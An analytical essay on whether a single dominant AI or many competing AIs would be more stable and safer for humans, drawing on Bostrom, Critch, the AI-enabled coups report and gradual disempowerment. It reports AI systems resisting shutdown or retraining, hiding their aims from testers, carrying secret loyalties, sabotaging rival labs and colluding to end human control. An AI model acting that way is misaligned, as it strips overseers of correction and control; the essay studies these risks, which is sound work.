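# Would a single advanced AI or a population of AIs be more stable, and can the outcome be engineered?

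## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Philosophers, economists, biologists and international relations scholars who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many powerful systems the world will end up with. Some expect a single system, or a single group in control of one, to gain lasting dominance. Others expect many systems of comparable power, none able to subdue the rest. The disagreement matters for policy because measures that help bring about one outcome tend to hinder the other.

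Two hypothetical futures illustrate the range of outcomes. In one, a government runs a secret AI project whose systems begin to do the project's research. Within a year, they are far ahead of any foreign AI. The government uses them to design weapons that can disable other countries' nuclear forces, makes demands that nobody can refuse, and shuts down every rival project. An online essay, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, describes a similar scenario in which a nuclear-armed state secretly reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before anyone else.

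In the other future, dozens of companies and governments reach the same level within months of one another, and nobody is in charge of the whole. Their systems run factories, negotiate contracts, defend networks against each other's attacks and copy each other's better methods. A firm that falls behind loses its customers to a competitor.

At the end of 2026 the world looks more like the future with many developers. Several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest models, and the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) are some months behind. The systems are already hard to count, because one company can run a population by itself. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026.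 AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), traces a line of programs from AlphaEvolve, which uses AI to generate and test solutions and keep the better ones, to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which applies that loop to AI agents themselves. The secret project scenario becomes more plausible if the loop speeds up inside one company well before the others have it, but if all of them get it at about the same time, the balance between them may change little.

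### From one system to a vast population

The usual name for rule by one is a *singleton*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent internal or external threats to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It need not be a machine. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a moral code that its followers enforce on everyone. A treaty with real power of enforcement would qualify by the same logic. Many independent agents could also pursue their own ends under a singleton, as citizens do in a liberal state.

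In a *unipolar outcome*, one AI system, or one group controlling AI, ends up dominant. In a *multipolar outcome*, several AI systems or groups hold comparable power and none can subdue the rest.

These labels cause confusion because writers count different things. In one story in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the nuclear powers agree to put all frontier AI development in one heavily inspected data centre complex, where they eventually build a superintelligence that serves all their governments. The essay calls this "multipolar" because no nation has gained the upper hand. By Bostrom's definition, it would be a singleton as soon as no member could break away. Both descriptions are fair, since there is one AI but several human powers. A forecast of how many AIs there will be is therefore different from a forecast of how many powers will control them. Similarly, if those 10,000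 agents all answer to one company, they count as one power in a contest between companies.

Polarity is also a scale. Inoue, in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), distinguishes a multipolar scenario, in which a few states or corporations hold an oligopoly of advanced AI, from an "ecosystem" scenario that grew out of the Japanese alignment community, in which many different AIs, people and firms depend on one another. The two scenarios call for different analytical tools. An analysis of three players has to consider who will ally with whom, but among a million players individual choices matter little, and the economics of markets or the theory of evolution gives more guidance. A world can also move along the scale. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes a multipolar world in which treaties or other outside factors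 keep any system from becoming dominant, and adds that a later shift in power could still produce a singleton.

### What it takes to pull away

One competitor can end the contest only if it has a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take lasting control over all rivals. Bostrom introduced the phrase in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with complete world domination as the standard. Takahashi makes the test stricter and more useful by requiring an effective countermeasure to every move the opponents could make. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the advantage is relative to its surroundings, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. The entry also cautions that domination may require far more than the power to destroy, since the holder may have to withstand future attacks as well as present ones.

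It is hard to judge whether a lead amounts to a decisive advantage, as an argument about the atomic bomb shows. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader proposed that the United States might have had such an advantage in 1945, because it could have bombed Soviet cities and rebuilt its small stock of weapons before the Soviet Union recovered. Another reader doubted this. The Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few more cities might only have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle that counterfactual, but the exchange shows that being the only country with a terrible weapon does not prove a decisive advantage.

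Whether a very advanced AI gives its owner a decisive advantage depends on the AI that competitors have at the time, which will also have improved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such an AI could plausibly give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors who have only today's AI, but not over those whose systems are slightly behind.

Three more terms describe the race. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Lag* is the time by which the second project trails the first. How much a lag matters depends on how long the takeoff lasts. A six-month lag would matter little in a twenty-year takeoff but could matter a great deal in a six-week one.

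*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct fit what humans want, but it is hard to say which humans should count. A system that faithfully carries out a dictator's wishes may not fit what anyone else wants, so making AI obedient would not settle the question of polarity.

### Three senses of "stable"

People who call an outcome stable may mean that the arrangement of power lasts, so that a sole ruler stays in sole control or rivals remain rivals. They may also mean that the aims of those in power last, or that humans stay safe and keep a say in what happens. An argument for stability in one of these senses is easily mistaken for an argument for stability in another.

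A lasting tyranny is the clearest example of the gap. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on global problems, says in *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades. They tend to fall to internal resistance, war or succession problems. The economist Bryan Caplan has worried about an exception, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes as a global totalitarian regime that lasts for an extremely long time. AI might produce one, because automated surveillance could catch resistance early, a world regime would have no foreign enemy to fight, and a machine ruler would not grow old. Such a regime's power would be very stable, and its aims might be too, but that stability would be the worst part for the people living under it.

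In an extreme case of this, *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists three "stable" outcomes: unipolar, multipolar, and existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Calling catastrophe stable is correct if "stable" refers only to power.

A ruler's power can also outlast its aims. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) observes that advanced AIs may design descendants that have little in common with their parents after a single generation. If a lone ruling AI designed its own replacement every few months, each version might hand undisputed control to the next, yet after a century the ruler's aims might bear no relation to the original ones. *Lock-in* means protecting a state of affairs so well that later generations cannot change it, and a ruler could lock in its own position without locking in its aims.

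Humans can also do well while power changes hands. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, recounts how Internet Explorer, once dominant, lost its users to faster and safer browsers such as Chrome. Those users benefited from the change. A dominant AI developer or AI system, unlike a browser, might resist being replaced. Still, the example distinguishes two things that a multipolar world could preserve: the existence of several competitors and the survival of any particular one. A market can have several competitors for decades while new firms replace all the original ones.

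### When natural selection applies

Where many systems compete, the outcome may owe little to anyone's plan. Darwin's theory explains how a population can change in a definite direction although no member intends it, and the biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the theory to three conditions:

- Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
- Different rates of copying: some kinds survive and multiply faster than others.
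- Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in whatever made the parents succeed.

The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. Inheritance need not be genetic. Lewontin stressed that the mechanism makes no difference, and cultural inheritance would do. Scarcity isn't required either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can eat still undergo selection if one divides faster, because its share of the total keeps rising.

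If one type multiplies *m* times as fast as another in each generation, the ratio between them changes by a factor of *m*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* generations. In Lewontin's example from the evening primrose, one kind of pollen beats another by 2.7 to 1, which makes the weaker type ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. A smaller advantage has the same effect, but more slowly. Suppose two families of AI models start with equal compute, and one family's compute grows by 50% in each generation while the other's grows by 40%. After 34 generations, the faster-growing family has more than ten times as much compute as the other.

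Applying this to AI requires an equivalent of a family tree. An *AI lineage* is a line of AI systems in which each is a copy of an earlier one, learned from it, or came from its designs. Lo and Zhao group systems similarly, by a shared policy passed down through a model family or training recipe, and they count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation. At three months to a year per cycle, 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation, and the 34 generations in the example above would take between eight and a half and 34 years. The *fitness* of a system or lineage is the rate at which people or other systems copy it or give it resources, regardless of its value to humans, so a flattering chatbot that millions of people pay for is fitter than an honest one that nobody uses.

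Hendrycks argues that AI meets all three conditions because developers build many different systems, they base new ones on old ones, and the market spreads some far more widely than others. His argument seems hard to deny, but it establishes only that AI populations will change under selection, not which traits will become common. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to spread, while Lo and Zhao find circumstances in which selection favors systems that help people.

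Much depends on who does the selecting. In Harris's model, AIs supply the variation by designing their successors, and humans set the fitness by deciding how much compute each successor's line receives. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support a distinction other biologists had drawn between "breeder" settings, which humans control, and open "ecosystem" settings. They object that nobody has made the distinction measurable, so a regulator cannot tell when a system has crossed from one setting to the other. Selection between independent lineages also requires several of them. A singleton could end that selection by deciding what gets copied, though competition among its own internal parts might continue.

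### Four questions

This question combines four others that need different kinds of evidence: whether a single advanced AI or a population of AIs is more likely, which would last, which would be safer for humans, and whether people can choose between them.

The outcome that leaders are more likely to pursue may also be the less safe one, as rough estimates in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* illustrate. The paper gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project will attempt a unipolar outcome and a one-third chance that it will attempt a multipolar one. It puts the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe at one quarter for the unipolar attempt and three quarters for the multipolar attempt. Multiplying these gives about a 17% chance of a unipolar world that turns out tolerably, a 25% chance of a multipolar one that does, and a 58% chance of catastrophe. The arithmetic is correct,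 but the inputs are one person's guesses with no model behind them.

The number of rulers alone does not determine safety. Aristotle sorted governments by how many people rule and for whose benefit, and Inoue applies this scheme to AI. A lone superintelligence would resemble a philosopher king if alignment succeeds and a tyrant if it fails. A few competing powers could form an aristocracy or, more probably in Inoue's view, a self-serving oligarchy. A broad ecosystem could be a well-ordered republic or mob rule. Inoue considers the ecosystem the most promising, but this judgement depends on the assumption that its members, including humans, need one another. Whether AIs would continue to need humans is a large part of the question.

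How long an outcome lasts is a separate question, and it has to be asked for each of the three senses. Lo and Zhao divide alignment in a similar way. In their model, whether alignment emerges, whether it persists, and whether there is enough of it for humans to survive are distinct questions, and a favourable answer to one does not guarantee a favourable answer to the next.

The two outcomes call for nearly opposite policies, so a government can hardly pursue both at full strength. According to *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a state that wanted sole dominance would need secrecy, speed and heavy spending on military research, while a lasting balance would in most cases need inspections, openness and agreements between nuclear powers. The time to choose may also be short, because once one party holds a decisive strategic advantage, only that party can choose.

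## The argument that a single controller would last

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom set it out in the 2005 paper that defines the term "singleton". He regards the question as open but thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not. He is more cautious about how long a singleton would last, writing that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging.

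The claim that a singleton would last is partly true by definition, since a singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy and would never fall if it kept that power. The claim still needs an argument that a real government or machine could acquire that power and keep it.

Bostrom cites a long historical trend as evidence that a singleton will form. Humans lived in bands of hunter-gatherers, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added regional alliances and international institutions. If the trend continued far enough, it would end in a single unit. This is fairly weak support because large political units have often broken up. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires dissolved. Technology could also push either way. Bostrom expects reliable lie detection to help a central ruler and cryptography to help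 people evade one.

People may also come to want a singleton because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers cannot. Every side in an arms race might prefer that all of them stop, but none can safely stop alone. Bostrom similarly worries that rival space colonisers might burn up unowned resources in the rush to claim them. An authority that could bind everyone would remove both problems. If states created it by agreement before anyone pulled ahead, it might also share the benefits of new technology more fairly than a lone winner would. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, so another catastrophe might build support for something stronger.

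Hoffman argues in *Paths to singleton* that a multipolar world can become a singleton but a singleton does not change back, because it has both the motive and the means to suppress any potential equal. Suppose a multipolar world has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a singleton. If singletons never fail, the chance that the world is under one after 500 years is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92%. If singletons also collapse at a rate of 0.5% a year, the world spends only half its time under one in the long run.

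The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the permanence that Hoffman assumes. Hoffman also assumes that agents with the same goals coordinate well enough to count as one agent, which rules out one of the more likely ways for a singleton to fall apart. The framework does allow that a multipolar arrangement could persist if a singleton is infeasible or too expensive.

### Stopping selection

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives another reason to want a singleton, which is that competition might otherwise eliminate everything humans value. The paper imagines a society of uploads, human minds that run on computers. An upload can save effort by paying specialist programs to do its arithmetic, then its writing, then its personal decisions. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. Eventually the economy may be enormous and contain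 nobody who is conscious. In a milder scenario, the workers remain conscious, but endless drudgery has replaced love, games, art and friendship.

Bostrom calls beings that keep consciousness and worthwhile pursuits "eudaemonic". He argues that they flourish today partly because human evolution has not caught up with modern conditions. Most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible, and human children take years to grow up, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves and double their population in days, which would drive average income down towards subsistence.

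A ban on harmful variants would not be enough. Engineers could prevent random copying errors, but new traits can also come from learning, upgrades and combinations of existing parts. Some people alive today would already happily copy themselves endlessly and give up leisure. Bostrom instead proposes changing which traits succeed, for example by taxing outsourced minds and subsidising eudaemonic ones.

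A single country could adopt that policy, but its economy would grow more slowly. If it grew by 3% a year and an equally large rival's grew by 4%, the country's share of their combined output would fall from half to less than 1% in 500 years. Selection would then be acting on countries instead of individuals. A singleton has no outside competitor, so it could keep the policy indefinitely.

Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds to rule these scenarios out. There is also a serious objection to the idea that competition would lead to disaster. An AI that wants many happy people in the distant future has as much reason as a pure maximiser to work, save and expand now, and it can spend its wealth on happiness later. Selection would then favour patience rather than any particular final goal.

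Whether this objection succeeds depends on how many resources it takes to keep a goal intact through centuries of work and redesign. If it takes very few, humane AIs can compete without a singleton to protect them. If no amount of resources can preserve a goal, a singleton would lose its aims too. Bostrom's argument is strongest between those extremes, where preserving a goal is possible but takes so many resources that only a ruler without rivals can spare them.

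### What AI would change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for extreme durability in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals, and to run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or more.

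The argument begins with the ability to store a digital mind whole, including the dispositions it would bring to a case its makers never imagined. Centuries later, officials could start up an exact copy and ask it what the rules require. The founders of a state can leave a written constitution, but they will not be there to interpret it, and later judges read it with different assumptions.

Digital storage also allows error correction. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of every bit, and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping before the next check. If the machine resets each bit to the majority value, an error survives only when at least two of the three copies flip, which happens about three times in a million. Extra copies and more frequent checks reduce the risk further, and copies at distant sites protect the data against fires and earthquakes.

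AI also removes the problem of succession, since a machine ruler can move to new hardware as the old wears out. Its AI officials can do the same, so the regime doesn't need to train and indoctrinate a new generation every few decades.

An AI's goals are harder to preserve than its data. Whatever goals today's neural networks have are spread through the same parameters as their skills, so further training can alter both. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, and could learn and improve without changing that file, protecting the file would be enough. A cautious AI ruler could use archived versions of itself to test each successor, and hand over power only after the successor passed.

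The last step in the argument is enforcement. Human rulers depend on soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order or join a revolt. AI systems that reliably obeyed could do those jobs without that risk, and could also watch the rest of the population.

These steps address the usual causes of collapse, but a regime would need an extremely low annual risk of falling to last for very long periods. A regime with a constant 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk must stay below about one in 1.4 million, which has no precedent among human institutions. A regime might reach that level by reducing its risk as it learned, but it would first have to survive the early period.

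### Objections to its internal stability

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a magazine essay, argues that any singleton would break apart. A world ruler needs subordinate agencies to do different jobs, and these agencies compete for resources even if they agree on ultimate values, as branches of an army do. Some disagreements are also too large to settle by thought. To learn whether an industrial or an ecological way of producing things works better, a civilisation may have to build both, which creates factions with their own interests. States hold such factions together partly through fear of outsiders, which a singleton would not have.

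Most of this evidence comes from humans, who have careers and families to protect regardless of their official duties. Two copies of an AI could have different information but still want the same result, and could then pool what they know or ask a third copy to decide. The ruler could also reset any copy that had changed too much.

This reply applies only to some kinds of goal. Identical copies that each have the goal "keep me running" still have conflicting interests, because "me" refers to a different copy in each case. Experience could also cause the copies' goals to diverge. A copy that is rewarded for defending one data centre over ten years may come to value that data centre above the others. Frequent resets would prevent this but would also erase what the copy had learned.

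A ruler that redesigns itself could drift from its original values, since Harris points out that AIs may build successors very unlike themselves. An essay in Palladium adds that values can lose their meaning even if nobody changes them. It argues that the eighteenth-century ideal of liberty has become ambiguous in America, partly because it succeeded. A ruler told to protect "persons" might face the same difficulty once minds can merge, split and copy themselves.

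The archive is a partial answer. A singleton can consult the original mind about each new case, and it can redesign itself slowly because no competitor is about to overtake it. But an archived mind may judge badly in a world it doesn't understand, and teaching it about that world changes it. The singleton would therefore have to trade off fidelity against competence. It could stay faithful most easily by also freezing the world around it, but that world, though stable, might be a terrible place to live.

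The essay also makes a mathematical objection. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, spent many years looking for AI designs that would provably keep their values, but found none. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system strong enough to do arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI that reasoned only by such proofs would therefore have trouble trusting a successor that reasoned the same way.

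That result rules out a certain kind of guarantee, but a regime can last without one. Engineers rely on aircraft software without a general proof that their own reasoning is sound. They test the software and accept a small risk. A singleton could do the same with its successors if its tests were good enough to keep the risk tiny over many generations. The failure to find a proof does not rule this out, but gives no reason to think doing so would be easy.

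Simultaneous failures are a more practical danger. The three-copy calculation works only if errors are independent. Copies that share a design flaw may all give the same wrong answer, which a majority vote would then accept. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because they all ran the same software. In a world government made of identical AIs, a single flaw could likewise cause every ministry to fail at once.

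A single controller could reduce the risk from shared weaknesses by using several independent designs, installing updates in one region at a time and keeping old versions ready to take over. Bostrom notes that a singleton may deliberately maintain internal diversity. But different designs are more likely to disagree, and agencies that can survive without one another are better able to rebel. A singleton made of identical copies would be more unified but would have the same weaknesses throughout, and I know of no general result that shows how much diversity is best.

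A singleton's lack of rivals endangers its subjects more than its hold on power. Bostrom concedes that a world of many states can limit bad government, because competitors overtake a stagnant state, neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, and reformers can copy what works abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and he describes the danger as having all the eggs in one basket. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that even well-meaning people should not lock in their best current guesses, because they would also lock in errors they cannot yet see.

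Bostrom replies that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could compare them and learn. That might work if the ruler wanted correction, but otherwise the variety would last only as long as the ruler allowed.

### Two ways to lock humans out

Humans could lose control to an AI that acts for itself. This would happen if alignment failed and the system pursued an aim its developers did not intend, then took over enough infrastructure and weapons to prevent anyone from shutting it down or retraining it.

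They could also lose it to other humans. In the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize a state. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that it could happen in established democracies. The risk arises once AI surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber attack.

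An ordinary coup needs many people, and their refusal can stop it. AI weakens that protection in three ways, according to the report:

- Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If an army then adopted those systems, it would be installing the conspirator's agents itself.
- A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems, and so plan an attack that nobody else could match.

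Better alignment techniques would make a takeover by AI less likely, but a human usurper could use the same techniques to make an AI workforce obedient. Obedience is safe for the public only if someone checks whose orders the systems follow. A human takeover could also turn into an AI takeover. A dictator who hands the army, the police and the power supply to AI has no human force left to restrain it if it proves disloyal.

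A human ruler's power and aims might not last as long as an AI's, because human rulers change their minds, quarrel and die. A human coup could therefore leave room for later reform, though less if the ruler instructed the AI to go on enforcing his wishes after his death.

### From possible to likely

The argument from exact copies, error correction and obedient enforcement supports the claim that an AI-based order could last far longer than any human one. No known law of nature seems to prevent this. But it will happen only if someone gains a decisive strategic advantage, wants to make it permanent, has AI reliable enough to do so, and avoids a fatal mistake at the start. If there were five such requirements, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of meeting all five would be about 17%.

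Those numbers are only an illustration, and the published estimates also rest on judgement. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Davidson, estimates the likelihood of AI-enabled coups at 10% over 30 years. That figure is for seizures of power, and a regime that took power with AI could still fall ten years later. *Here Are The Pathways* describes the coup threat as convincing but newly formulated, with little empirical work behind it.

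Permanent rule would become more likely the more often a group gained a decisive advantage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups would hold such an advantage in turn without any of them using it to entrench itself. If permanent rule is feasible, the series would continue only as long as every leader declined it or failed at it. The number of such opportunities depends largely on whether rivals can keep any one party from getting that far ahead.

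## The argument that many AIs would hold one another in check

An AI can take lasting control only if it disarms its rivals before they catch up. In a close race it may never get the chance, and several AIs of similar power would then have to coexist. Their balance could last if the weaker ones combined against any that grew too strong. This arrangement might also be safer for humans than rule by one AI, though that is much harder to show.

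### Too little time to win

A leading AI has to turn its intelligence into control of the world, and most ways of doing that are slow. Elections are years apart, so political influence takes time to build. A company would probably need more than a few months to earn enough to buy up the world's chips. Even a biological attack on a competitor's staff might take weeks or months to prepare. If the second project is three months behind, it may finish its own AI before any of these plans succeeds.

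Cyberattack is the main exception. An AI that broke into a competitor's computers could delete its models or plant small faults that spoil its training unnoticed. But the defenders would have AI nearly as good as the attacker's, and could use it to find the security flaws in their own networks first.

Safety measures also make a multipolar world more likely. Good network security that stops a misaligned AI from sabotaging other projects also stops an aligned AI from shutting down misaligned competitors.

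### Coalitions against the leader

A leader that cannot win quickly might still outgrow everyone else. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, more land supports more cities, which pay for more soldiers, who conquer more land. A good player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually stays ahead. Human opponents are harder to beat because they can foresee the leader winning and form an alliance. Games between experienced players often settle into two blocs of nearly equal strength.

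Suppose one AI has 30% of the world's power and seven others have 10% each. If power adds up, the leader can defeat any two of them, but four together can defeat the leader. They must act before the leader's share passes half, because after that even all of them together would lose. But each would prefer to let the others do the fighting, and the leader can offer any of them a private deal. States have faced the same temptations, and have sometimes united against a leading power and sometimes failed to.

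The AIs could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing to divide resources in proportion to their power. That arrangement might be very stable, but a group with almost no power, as humans might be by then, would get almost nothing from it.

The coalition argument also assumes that the rivals remain separate. Large human organisations have trouble staying united. A pharaoh who sends a general to conquer a province has to worry that the general will want to be pharaoh, and that the tax collectors will keep the taxes. These problems help explain why no ancient empire grew to cover the world. An AI could send a copy of itself instead, and exchange information with it far faster than people can talk. If that removed most of these problems, an AI could keep growing well past the size at which human empires broke up.

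Two AIs might also merge by combining their goals into a compromise and building one system to pursue it. If members of the merged system did better than outsiders, the outsiders would have reason to join, and a balance of power could turn into a singleton without a war. The singleton's goals would reflect a bargain among its members, so they might be less arbitrary than those of a lone AI that won a race, but it would be just as hard to remove.

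Merging has limits. Light takes about 16 minutes to cross Earth's orbit, so a mind of that size would need at least that long to send a signal from one side to the other. A colony at the nearest star would wait more than eight years for a reply from home, so it would have to make its own decisions. The parts of a merged mind could also diverge, as a singleton's copies might, and start to multiply at the expense of the whole, as cancer cells do in a body.

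### Learning from mistakes

A multipolar world allows more than one attempt at alignment. A mistake in a singleton's aims could be permanent. If many developers keep building AIs, a flawed system soon faces newer ones, whose makers can learn from what went wrong. Today's alignment methods came from this kind of trial and error. Researchers in 2015 had never seen a large language model and could hardly have worked out how to train one to be helpful.

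However, people can learn only from failures they notice and survive. Developers learn little from testing an AI that hides its aims, and the AI may pass those aims to later models that train on its output.

A world with many AIs might stay safe even if one of them is rogue, much as a society with some violent criminals can be safe because other people outnumber them and support a police force. This works if defence roughly keeps pace with attack. If a single AI could cause a global catastrophe, having many would be a disadvantage. If each of 100 AIs had an independent 1% chance of being that dangerous, the chance that at least one of them was would be about 63%.

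### If one AI in ten is aligned

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a thought experiment to argue for many AIs. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. In a unipolar outcome, there is a 10% chance that the one ruling AI is aligned, while in a multipolar outcome with a large population, about 10% of the AIs will be. They judge the multipolar outcome safer because humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of AIs is aligned. Even without a critical mass, humans might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

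The expected aligned share is 10% in both worlds, so the argument depends on there being some reason to prefer a guaranteed tenth to a one-in-ten chance of everything. Survival could be one, because if a tenth of the world's resources is enough for people to live well, a guaranteed tenth is far better than a gamble on all of them.

But a 10% minority might not be able to secure 10% of the resources, or even human survival. The argument depends on how many aligned AIs are enough, and on whether their successes and failures are independent. If *p* is the chance that each AI is aligned, *n* is the number of AIs and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the aligned share is

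*p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*].

With *p* = 0.1 and 100 independent AIs (*ρ* = 0), the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so the aligned share will almost always be close to 10%. At *ρ* = 0.5 it is about 21 points, compared with 30 for a single AI. It would still be about 21 points with a million AIs, because a larger *n* shrinks only the second term in the brackets.

The alignment of different AIs could be correlated because their developers use the same methods and data. In a simple model, one shared draw has a 10% chance of being aligned. Each AI has a 71% chance of taking the result of that draw, and otherwise gets its own draw with the same 10% chance. This gives a correlation of about 0.5 between any two AIs. The table shows the chance that enough AIs are aligned, for several values of "enough".

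| Aligned AIs needed out of 100 | A single AI rules | 100 independent AIs | 100 AIs with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 98% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| 15 | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.2% | 10% |

A population of 100 independent AIs is much safer than a single AI if five aligned ones are enough to keep the rest in check, and much less safe if it takes 20. The two are about equally safe if it takes 14 or 15. Correlation between the AIs removes most of the difference, since 100 AIs that are all aligned or all misaligned together are much like one.

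Nobody knows how many aligned AIs would be enough to keep misaligned ones in check. In a population of 100, 90 misaligned AIs with different goals might compete for the support of the ten aligned ones. But if all 90 wanted to end human control, they could cooperate to do that and win easily. The number of AIs is also a crude measure of their influence, because one aligned AI with half the world's compute could matter more than 50 small ones.

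Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their judgement tentative. They worry that AIs might fight long, indecisive wars with humans as the civilian casualties. They concede that if such wars were likely enough, one gamble on a single AI could be safer.

### A balance that leaves people out

Peace between AIs would not guarantee that humans do well. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how humanity could die out without any AI ever trying to seize power.

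The story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Firms that let it make the decisions negotiate faster and earn more, so their competitors have to adopt it too. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mostly with one another. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from any company outside it. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous payoffs, and sell excellent goods to the public at very low prices. Regulators applying antitrust law look for harm to consumers and find none.

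Board members can no longer tell whether these companies serve humanity or are only keeping it content. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the factories, which are also too well defended to shut down. The companies keep producing and gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract the business and the strict ones relax theirs. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure leads there regardless of who takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Fixing or closing one company would therefore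 change little. To change the ending, people would have to reduce the competitive pressure.

One objection is that this scenario requires ordinary misalignment in at least some of the AIs. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would pay them, and those who needed clean air would spend money on it. Competition explains why firms produce as much as they can, but not why people stop receiving the proceeds.

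The missing step could be a loss of oversight. Suppose a board meets its automated chief executive every week. A competitor's AI makes decisions in minutes, so the board cuts the meetings to one a month and later drops them. Like states in an arms race, each board would fall behind if it slowed down alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar incentive for firms to deploy AI whose work nobody has verified. Without shared ways to check that work and a price on liability, the market drifts towards a "Hollow Economy" with booming activity and little human control.

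This makes the story more believable, but also makes it partly about AIs that stop doing what their owners want. Better alignment would then help more than Critch suggests, provided the AIs stayed aligned when nobody was checking.

### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the proceeds might stop reaching people even if each AI does as it is told, because economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A shopper can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the shopper earns a wage too. If AI does the work instead, the money that paid those wages goes elsewhere.

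States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which gives even dictators a reason to avoid making everyone's life unbearable. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need its citizens even less.

Culture has so far depended on human minds to survive, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI may reduce that dependence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models easily slipped into the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it.

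Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy. Suppose humans do 95% of all spending at the start, their spending grows by 2% a year, and spending by AI-run firms on their own projects grows by 20%. After 40 years, the human share of spending has fallen below 3%, but most people would have noticed only that they were getting richer, because human spending has more than doubled.

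Absolute disempowerment begins when people can no longer afford what they need. The supply of land, unlike that of phones, can't grow much, so if AI firms want land for data centres and solar panels, its price may rise with their budgets instead of with human incomes. That could make food expensive even if entertainment is cheap and plentiful.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another moves the problem to the second institution. If people voted for a government that taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. If the state's interests later diverged from theirs, they would have less power to resist.

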